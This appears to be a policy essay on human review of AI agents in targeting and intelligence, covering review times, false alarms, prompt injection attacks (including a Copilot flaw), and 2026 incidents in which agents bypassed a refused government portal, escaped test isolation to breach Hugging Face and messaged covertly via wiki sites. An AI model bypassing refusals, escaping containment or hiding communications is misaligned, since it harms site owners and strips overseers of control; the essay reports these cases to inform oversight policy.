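The best-known claim about very short reviews comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said reviewers spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, often only to confirm that the person was a man. They said the military had checked a sample of several hundred of the system's choices, found about 90 percent correct, and then allowed officers to rely on it.

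The Israeli military denied this. It said that it had no AI system that identified militants or predicted whether someone was a militant, and that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the review logs. The rules may have required an independent examination that some officers didn't carry out. The 20-second figure comes from people who say they took part. Their testimony is stronger evidence than rumour, but it doesn't show how common the practice was.

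If the officers' account is right, their check could have prevented few mistakes. An error rate of 10 percent among 37,000 people means 3,700 wrongly marked, and confirming that a target is a man would catch only the women among those 3,700. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check the whole list in 206 hours. At 20 minutes per name, it would take about 12,300 hours, or a month's work for 77 people. An army could find that much labour if it thought the check mattered.

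No comparable figure is available for Iran. More than 1,000 targets were struck in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That pace doesn't show how long each review took, because many people can work at once and the military had listed some of the sites years before.

### The case for speed

People can also die because intelligence arrives late. A mobile missile launcher that drives off before anyone can strike it may fire on a town that evening. In *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, Seck (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the US Air Force's special operations command, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the Iran war. Conley is judging his own tools, and outsiders can't check his claim, but the benefit he describes is plausible.

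Suppose launchers stay in one place for 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The probability that one is still there after *t* minutes is then *e*^(−*t*/30), which is 97 percent after a one-minute plan and 53 percent after a 19-minute plan. If a commander with the faster tool added five minutes of careful review, the probability would fall by 15 percentage points to 82 percent, still much higher than with the slower plan.

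The same calculation looks very different for a building. The school in Minab had stood there for almost a decade and would still have been there after another day of checking. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets isn't the same as responding to an attack without time to plan. The military wanted to strike many sites at once to cripple Iran's forces before they could respond, but staff could have finished checking the list before the strikes began.

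Software can also look at evidence that people would never reach. In 2022, an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Some of those images will clear a suspected target. Commercial pictures of Minab from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch, and a program that compared them with the targeting database might have sent the site back to a person for review. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to rule it out. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. These are promising uses of a fast agent because a false alarm takes up a few minutes of someone's time.

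A wider search for targets involves a different trade-off. Imagine 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. People can watch only 1,000 of them, so on average they will find at most two launchers. Software that scans all 10,000, recognises 90 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of other vehicles will find 18. It will also flag about 100 ordinary vehicles, so only around 15 percent of its alerts will be right. The software finds many launchers that people would miss, but someone still has to check which alerts are right.

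*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 American raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. Shabibi also studied Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians there. The number of strikes that relied on Maven is still classified, so a rise in civilian harm after its introduction doesn't show that Maven caused it.

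Commanders and political leaders also decide how fast a campaign should go. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), says that the targeting systems don't address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory, and that leaders have confused the two. The pace also determines how long reviewers can spend on each target. If 100 reviewers each work eight hours, an order to strike 1,000 targets in a day leaves 48 minutes for each one, and an order to strike 500 leaves 96.

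## What happens when agents are deceived, mistaken or exceed their authority?

Even a long review won't expose a false report if everything the reviewer can see agrees with it. The report may be false because of an error in a sensor or program, or because an opponent arranged the evidence to mislead the agent. An agent can also exceed its authority by gathering accurate information from a place it had no permission to enter. In each case, the damage depends on who notices the problem, how soon they notice it, and what they can still change.

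### Five missiles in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, followed within minutes by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would have wanted most of that time to decide whether to retaliate.

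Petrov had other information to weigh against the alarm. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. The satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, although real missiles would still have been below their horizon. In 1999 he told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* that he had decided after about five minutes to report a false alarm, and that he had put the odds at fifty-fifty. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

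Radar also provided another check on the warning. If the missiles had been real, the radars would have detected them some minutes later, though by then the leaders would have lost part of their time to respond. The popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war goes too far, because much of the story comes from Petrov himself and several people stood between his report and any launch. His reasoning would also have failed against a small but real attack.

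### One minute in 2003

The crew of an American Patriot air-defence battery had much less information. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, the battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery itself appeared to be under attack.

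A British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general and included little on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

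Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had identified the jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but gave no order to fire. The launchers were in automatic mode, so they fired as soon as they were ready. The officer seems to have believed that firing still required a human decision.

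Petrov could compare the alarm with what he thought a real attack would look like. The Patriot crews could have made a similar comparison, but they needed somebody to work it out for them beforehand. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the war and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so roughly 30 percent of alarms would be false. An alarm for an anti-radiation missile was even more likely to be false, because aircraft launch those missiles and Iraq's air force didn't fly during the war.

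Nobody can work that out in a minute with a missile apparently on the way. Commanders could have done it in the weeks before, although they couldn't have known that Iraq's aircraft would stay on the ground. After the Tornado was lost, they had ten days to look for other ways the system might mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

### Decoys and false reports

Nobody was trying to fool the satellite or the Patriots, but an opponent can deliberately fool an agent by learning what it looks for and supplying it.

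Armies have used dummy tanks and aircraft as decoys for generations, and some recent tricks seem aimed at software. In 2023, Russian forces laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. A person looking at a picture of one would still see a bomber, but Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres made the aircraft harder for image-matching programs to recognise.

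Crews can also broadcast false positions unknowingly. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the shipping-data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day near the Gulf with disrupted satellite navigation. Many of their transponders broadcast wrong positions, sometimes on land, although the crews hadn't entered false data. If this happened on the maritime watch, an agent looking for ships with suspicious transponder data would find hundreds at once, most of them innocent.

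An opponent can also exploit the agent's rules without sending any false data. Suppose the watch's mandate requires the agent to order a radar image whenever a ship goes silent. A smuggler pays the crews of 40 fishing boats to switch off their transponders at different times before dusk. The agent orders 40 images, which uses up the day's budget, so none are left when the smuggler's tanker goes silent at nightfall. Every order followed the mandate, so only an officer who noticed the unusual number of silent boats would suspect anything. Reserving ten images for the officers to assign would make the trick less reliable, but it would leave some silent ships without an image on ordinary days.

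Planted reports can deceive an agent that reads them. An opponent might post on a sailors' forum that the tanker has gone into dry dock, or publish a false company record. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of about 150 websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of their answers. A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year tested four chatbots with different questions and found such claims in only about 5 percent of answers.

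The later study attributed most of the errors to a lack of good sources rather than to successful manipulation of the models. This is less reassuring for a watch than it might be for the public, because thousands of reliable pages cover an election but very few cover the movements of an obscure tanker. One planted page could therefore make up most of what the agent finds.

### Hostile text

A language-model agent can also mistake text on a web page for an order. The model receives the officers' instructions and the page's contents as one stretch of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. On the watch, a page about the tanker might contain a sentence, perhaps invisible to a human visitor, telling any software that reads it to stop following the ship. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Unlike a decoy, which misleads the agent about the world, it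 can change what the agent is trying to do.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Labs disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and files. A hostile email could have made Copilot leak internal information without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Outside researchers found the problem in time to prevent it, but an employee using Copilot would have had little chance of noticing it.

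AI companies have reduced the success rate of such attacks. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that hostile text had succeeded in 23.6 percent of its tests on a version of Claude that operates a web browser, and in 11.2 percent after the company added new defences. By November, attacks on a newer model succeeded about 1 percent of the time in a different test, which Anthropic still called a meaningful risk. An attacker can publish many pages, and if each had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 pages would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts probably aren't independent, since a model that resists a trick once is likely to resist it again, so the chance could be lower for an attacker who repeats one trick.

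The Australian AI Safety Institute's *When AI agents interact* advises organisations to assume that an agent connected to anonymous people or services might be attacked or manipulated, and to limit what it can reach internally. The watch could apply this advice by using one agent to read the open web and another, which never sees the web pages themselves, to order satellite images. The officers would lose some speed, and the first agent could still pass a false claim to the second.

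### One report counted three times

Asking several agents won't expose a false report if they share a source, as with the copied transponder broadcast. Suppose the officers think there is a 1 percent chance that the tanker is stopped over the seabed cable. Sources of a certain kind will report a ship there 90 percent of the time when it is there, and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by nine:

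odds after *n* reports = (1/99) × 9ⁿ

| Independent reports | Chance that the tanker is over the cable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 88% |

Now suppose that three agents report the tanker over the cable, but all three reports come from one forum post. One agent read the post, another read a news item based on it, and the third read a translation of the news item. There is only one independent report, so the correct probability is 8 percent. Officers who count the agents will think it is 88 percent and may send the patrol aircraft.

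The copying can be hard to see, because the three versions differ in wording, language and date. Agents can also copy from each other. If the first agent writes its finding into a shared database, the second may retrieve it the next day as an established fact. Intelligence staffs call this circular reporting, and it has long misled human analysts. Agents can make the same mistake within minutes and repeat it across hundreds of ships.

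Agents that run on the same model may misread different documents in the same way, so giving them separate sources doesn't fully solve the problem. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists shared blind spots, repeated mistakes and groupthink among the ways groups of agents fail.

To find the error, an officer has to trace the claim back to its original sources and count those instead of the agents reporting it. If there is only one source, the best next step is usually to check a channel that the suspected deceiver doesn't control. An optical image of the cable would use one of the watch's 40 daily pictures, but it would be better evidence than the opinions of ten more agents reading the web.

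### The Medicare files

An agent with good information and no opponent can still do something nobody wanted. In August 2026, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-security and signals intelligence agency, described an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this. ASD (2026) notes that the agent couldn't reverse it, and by the time anyone could object, it was too late to intervene.

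A more serious case began in June 2026, when OpenAI was training and testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent had an ordinary research task, which was to find out about medical spending in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts released to parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics site for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia.

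BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that, according to officials, the site refused the agent's request and the agent then bypassed the restriction. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the site held aggregated statistics and no individual records. Officials said the agent had also used three other government sites but obtained only public information from them.

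The table combines Information Age's timeline with dates reported by the *Guardian* and TechCrunch and relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the non-public files (early on 19 June in Australia) | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 55 |
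| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the Signals Directorate | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office knows by about this date | 93 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 24 September | The government makes the incident public | 98 |

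Nobody at either organisation is known to have noticed the access while it was happening. OpenAI found it only by reviewing what it described as "billions" of training and evaluation runs, a search it began after a larger incident in July. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems hadn't detected the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

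By August, no one could undo the access. Services Australia could still fix the weakness before anyone else found it, but only once it knew about it. OpenAI reported the incident 29 days after documenting it. The company says it wanted to finish its investigation and give a full account, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Checking before raising an alarm made some sense, especially in a search of that size, but a two-line warning would have let the agency start looking while OpenAI continued investigating.

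OpenAI added to the delay by sending its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Nine days before the warning, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Marles without mentioning the incident, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on *Guardian Australia*. Services Australia then took five days to confirm the problem, partly because of a weekend.

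AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised on 29 September and announced an Australian task force. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider making companies report such incidents within a set time. The government didn't publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so the account of what the agent read still depends heavily on OpenAI's own investigation.

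The refusal is the most useful detail for anyone writing a mandate. A human researcher who is refused a file normally accepts this or asks a supervisor. People who give an agent a research task may assume it will do the same and leave the rule unwritten. Software can also detect a refused request easily, which makes it a practical condition for escalation.

### Hugging Face

The July incident that prompted OpenAI's search involved many more agents. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models, running with reduced safeguards in a cyber-security test, got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

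In late July, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, on an outside assessment of the agents' behaviour. METR's report the following month, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), put the number of agents that had communicated without authorisation at about 1,200. If each had sent only ten messages, a person reading one every ten seconds would need over 33 hours to read them all. According to Fortune (2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked on 11–13 July.

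Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then the agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Hugging Face could still limit the damage, but Services Australia could not because it had detected nothing.

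OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the attack. The first warnings came about two months before it, when related activity began in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions, but monitoring helps only if someone acts on the first warning.

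### Rates that nobody knows

These incidents can't show how often agents exceed their authority, because the public hears mainly about cases that a victim detects or a company chooses to disclose. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, but only after journalists reported that a group of them had taken over a German site, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). In Australia, AI companies could still decide for themselves as of November whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

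The available figures differ widely. A few known incidents among billions of runs would suggest a tiny rate, but many of those runs may have had no way to reach an outside system, and the search may have missed some that did. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one cyber-security challenge 122 times and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 runs, or 8 percent. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. The test gave capable models a hacking task and internet access, so its rate is a poor guide to how an agent looking up port schedules would behave. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but that figure does not show how long the agents had been active before then.

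Two independent searches could give a better estimate of the total number of incidents. Suppose an AI company finds 20 incidents in its own records, the owners of affected sites find 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The company has found half of the owners' incidents. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 20 are about half of the total, which would be about 40. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate will be too low if both sides tend to notice the same obvious cases. The method also needs fuller reporting than companies or governments have provided so far.

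This evidence doesn't show how often military systems would fail in these ways. OpenAI's agents were in training or testing, often with reduced safeguards, and could reach the public internet. A military agent may run on a closed network with a short list of permitted tools, which would rule out some of these failures. But it would also face opponents with the money and motive to deceive it, and governments usually classify the results of such deception. The Patriot shootdowns became public because the victims were allied airmen. Outsiders would be much less likely to learn that a decoy had misled an agent for a week.

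## Which decisions do law and policy reserve to people?

An agent may inform a reserved decision, but only a person may make it. Legislatures reserve some decisions by statute, and officials reserve others by policy, which is easier to change. Most concern either the use of force or the surveillance of particular people, such as a country's own citizens. An agent choosing its next satellite image usually does neither, so few of these rules apply to it directly.

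### Force

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Arms Control Association, a disarmament group, notes that the directive doesn't define "appropriate". A commander who approves every target exercises judgement, and arguably so does one who switches on a missile-defence battery and lets it fire by itself. Keeping a human in the loop is therefore one way to comply, but the directive doesn't require it. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification study, was a Pentagon policy director when the 2023 version came out. He told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

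The directive requires senior officials to review and approve certain autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the military fields them, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver for an urgent need. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If an operator selects the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if software found the target, identified it and ranked it first.

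The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that aren't weapons, so it wouldn't apply to the maritime watch's agent. It also binds only the Department of Defense. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, objects that the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, doesn't have to follow it.

The law of armed conflict comes closer to regulating how forces gather information. People who plan an attack must take feasible steps to verify that the target is military. That duty applied to the strike on the school in Minab, whatever software the planners used. But what is feasible depends on the time and sources available, and the law doesn't specify which sources planners must check.

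CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system. This would bring some information-gathering agents under the directive. Officials would then have to decide where the chain begins, since an agent that tracks sanctioned tankers could provide information for either a missile strike or a customs case.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July that the definitions needed updating because people couldn't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by late November, so the 2023 wording is still the latest public text.

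NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, describes a revision of the US military's targeting doctrine, the official guidance on choosing what to strike, that was approved in April without public disclosure. The doctrine presents the human in the loop as current practice and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop. It also raises the possibility of completely autonomous systems, while warning of "serious moral and legal dilemmas".

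The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future. But the Pentagon didn't explain which decisions are critical, and an agent's choice of which database to consult rarely looks critical at the time.

### Nuclear weapons

The American commitment to human control of nuclear weapons covers the information that reaches the president as well as the use of force. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" would cover someone in Petrov's position, who has to judge what a warning means before it reaches a leader. Under this wording, software could detect a launch but arguably couldn't send the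 president an alarm that nobody had checked.

Later statements are narrower. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they didn't mention the information behind it. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI shouldn't compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

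The Biden administration had also turned the 2022 promise into a prohibition, in a framework issued alongside a presidential memorandum called NSM-25. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 cancelled NSM-25 "and associated guidance", and its published text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The cancellation doesn't mean the administration wants to automate nuclear decisions, and it may have kept the prohibition in a classified document. But the public commitment to have people check the information now depends mainly on a review by the previous administration.

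### Talks at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines. A group of government experts had until the treaty's review conference, scheduled for November 2026, to propose elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so one country can block a text. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

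Much of the argument over a treaty on autonomous weapons is about wording. Many governments want the treaty to require human control, and drafts have referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States has preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, described as central to the American position. Control suggests that someone can still change what a weapon does, whereas a commander may exercise judgement once, before launch.

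Neither phrase would do much to restrict an agent that only gathers information. The drafts cover weapons that can identify or select a target and also engage it, so they wouldn't cover an agent that finds a ship and reports it to an officer.

### When information counts as "collected"

Intelligence law applies earlier, when an agency collects information. Agencies have defined that moment differently, and the definition determines whether an autonomous agent can read a file without triggering any rules.

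Pentagon rules from 1982 (DoD 5240.1-R) treated information as collected only when it had been "received for use by an employee" of an intelligence unit in the course of official duties. Data gathered electronically also had to be "processed into intelligible form". A computer could therefore store many messages that the rules did not yet count as collected.

The Pentagon replaced this definition in 2016 when it issued Manual 5240.01, which remains its main public rulebook on the subject. Information now counts as collected when it is "received by a Defense Intelligence Component", even if no employee has looked at it and the unit does not keep it.

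Suppose the watch belongs to such a unit, and its agent copies 50,000 web pages about ships' crews in one night. Two hundred of the pages contain personal information about Americans, and the agent shows three of those to an officer. Under the 1982 definition, a lawyer could argue that the unit had collected only those three, but under the 2016 definition it has collected all 200. The unit must therefore have a permitted purpose for the information, use the least intrusive feasible means to get it, and decide within set periods whether it may keep the information.

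The 2016 definition of collection has exceptions that are hard to apply to agents. A web page isn't collected if an employee "simply viewed or accessed" it without copying, saving or using it in some way, so an officer who glances at a sailor's profile and closes it has collected nothing. An agent has to copy the text into its working memory to read it, and it uses what it reads to choose the next page, so it probably has collected the profile. But the manual also exempts information that "only momentarily passes through" a unit's computers, and an agent might delete the page a second later. The Pentagon wrote these exceptions before language-model agents existed, and they don't settle whether such an agent has collected the profile.

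The manual also requires the head of the unit or a delegate to decide whether to authorise collection when the volume or sensitivity of information about Americans raises special concerns, or when the method is especially intrusive. An agent that finds a huge leaked database may copy it before anyone considers whether this rule applies.

These protections mainly cover "U.S. persons", such as citizens and permanent residents. Most of the sailors on the watch's 1,000 ships would not qualify. European human-rights law protects people more broadly and applies even before a person reads the data. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to privacy applies at every stage of bulk interception, from the first capture of messages to their use by analysts. It found that the intrusion grows as the process moves from machines to people, which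 implies that a file nobody opens is still an intrusion, but a lesser one.

### Searching for Americans in Section 702 data

Rules can also require a person to approve searches of data an agency has already collected. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without individual warrants. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the government's estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. When Americans write to those targets, the agencies collect the Americans' messages too.

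FBI staff may search this data for an American's communications without a warrant, but since 2024 the law has required prior approval from an FBI supervisor or attorney, except in an emergency. Searches about certain politicians, political groups and journalists need approval from the deputy director. The statute defines a search by what it retrieves, so a search by a software agent should need the same approval as one typed by a person.

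FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence described this 34 percent rise as a slight increase. At about 20 searches a day, supervisors have time to think about each one. An agent making 2,000 lookups an hour, as in the maritime watch, would match the 2025 total in under four hours. If the FBI allowed such an agent to search this data, it would have to limit the agent's searches, hire many more supervisors or let supervisors spend very little time on each approval.

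The totals also depend on what the FBI counts as a search. In 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general described a filter in an FBI system that let staff pick out communications by participant. Department lawyers had concluded that using the filter was a search, but the FBI hadn't treated it as one. Autonomous agents could make this ambiguity much more common, because sorting and summarising a collection can reveal the same messages as searching it by a person's name.

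Congress failed to renew Section 702 in 2026. In April, the House rejected a five-year extension and an 18-month one. Trump then signed a stopgap that lasted until 30 April, according to the Associated Press's *Trump signs bill extending controversial surveillance powers until April 30* (2026). Later attempts at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties, according to Tucker's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). The authority lapsed on 12 June.

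Collection has continued anyway, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved a one-year certification in March and the law allows collection until that certification expires. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates the last day as 17 March 2027. The court approves search procedures along with each certification, so the approval rules should stay in force as long as collection continues. As of 18 November, Congress hadn't decided whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill.

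The main obstacle is disagreement over whether a judge should have to approve searches for Americans. A House amendment to require warrants failed on a 212–212 tie in 2024, and leaders blocked another vote in April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026). Supporters of warrants don't think the FBI should approve its own searches, and they point to past misuse, including FBI searches connected to racial-justice protests.

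The government says that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief relies on information from Section 702. That is a strong argument for collecting the information, but it has little bearing on warrants, because the proposal would not change the collection of foreigners' messages. The better argument against warrants is that investigators often search early, when they have a lead but not enough evidence to persuade a judge.

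### A minister and a judge

Britain already requires outside approval for some similar searches. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency that wants to intercept someone's communications or hack a device generally needs a warrant from a secretary of state. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve the warrant. The two approvals are called the double lock.

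The commissioner reviews whether the minister could properly conclude that the warrant was necessary and proportionate. In an urgent case, the minister can issue a warrant first, and the commissioner has until the end of the third working day afterwards to approve or cancel it. An agent could read many messages before then, so late approval protects people less when software does the reading.

The double lock also covers bulk interception, in which an agency captures large amounts of overseas communications. The agency needs a further warrant from the minister and commissioner to select the content of messages by reference to someone known to be in the British Islands (the UK, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man). An FBI supervisor can approve a comparable search for an American, although the British rule depends on where the person is and the American one mostly on nationality or residence.

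The minister and judge decide whether an intrusion is justified and set its limits, much as officers do when they write a mandate. A targeted warrant can last six months, and staff may make thousands of choices under it without either official approving each one.

In 2024, Parliament created a lighter procedure for large sets of personal data with "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy. An agency head can authorise the use of a dataset, and a judicial commissioner can approve a whole category in advance. This could suit an agent that needs thousands of public records. But such records can still reveal a lot when combined, as the sailor's crew list and port schedule did.

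### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Unlike the surveillance laws, the EU AI Act regulates how companies build a system as well as who may use it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under the article, providers should also help them watch for automation bias.

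Another article requires organisations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. Together, the two articles cover most of what meaningful oversight needs, but neither sets a minimum time for a review. An officer who has a stop button but only 1.4 seconds per decision might meet the listed requirements and still be unable to oversee much.

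The one decision that Article 14 of the EU AI Act reserves outright to people is whether a remote biometric identification is correct. Nobody may act on a match, such as one based on a person's face, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control where legislators consider it disproportionate, so some of the most serious uses may be exempt.

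The Act doesn't apply to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so a European navy could run the maritime watch without complying with Article 14. If a coastguard used the same software to recognise people crossing a border, the system would probably count as high-risk. It might not if it tracked only ships, even though a ship's movements show where its crew is.

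Article 14 doesn't yet apply to these systems. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as policing and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

### The Pentagon's strategy and the White House memorandum

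American policy put more emphasis on speed in 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy to make the department "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components, from front to back". The strategy's projects included Agent Network. According to the strategy, moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend. It also required officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days, so that suppliers couldn't prohibit legal uses.

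A 2021 Pentagon memo on responsible AI sets out six tenets, which include real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

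Ten projects, some at an early stage, are too few to show how common these gaps are. The staffing problem is clearer, since the division that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. The review's director, Alissa Czyz, said the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, applies to intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It bars them from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for following privacy law "at every level of command". It also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action.

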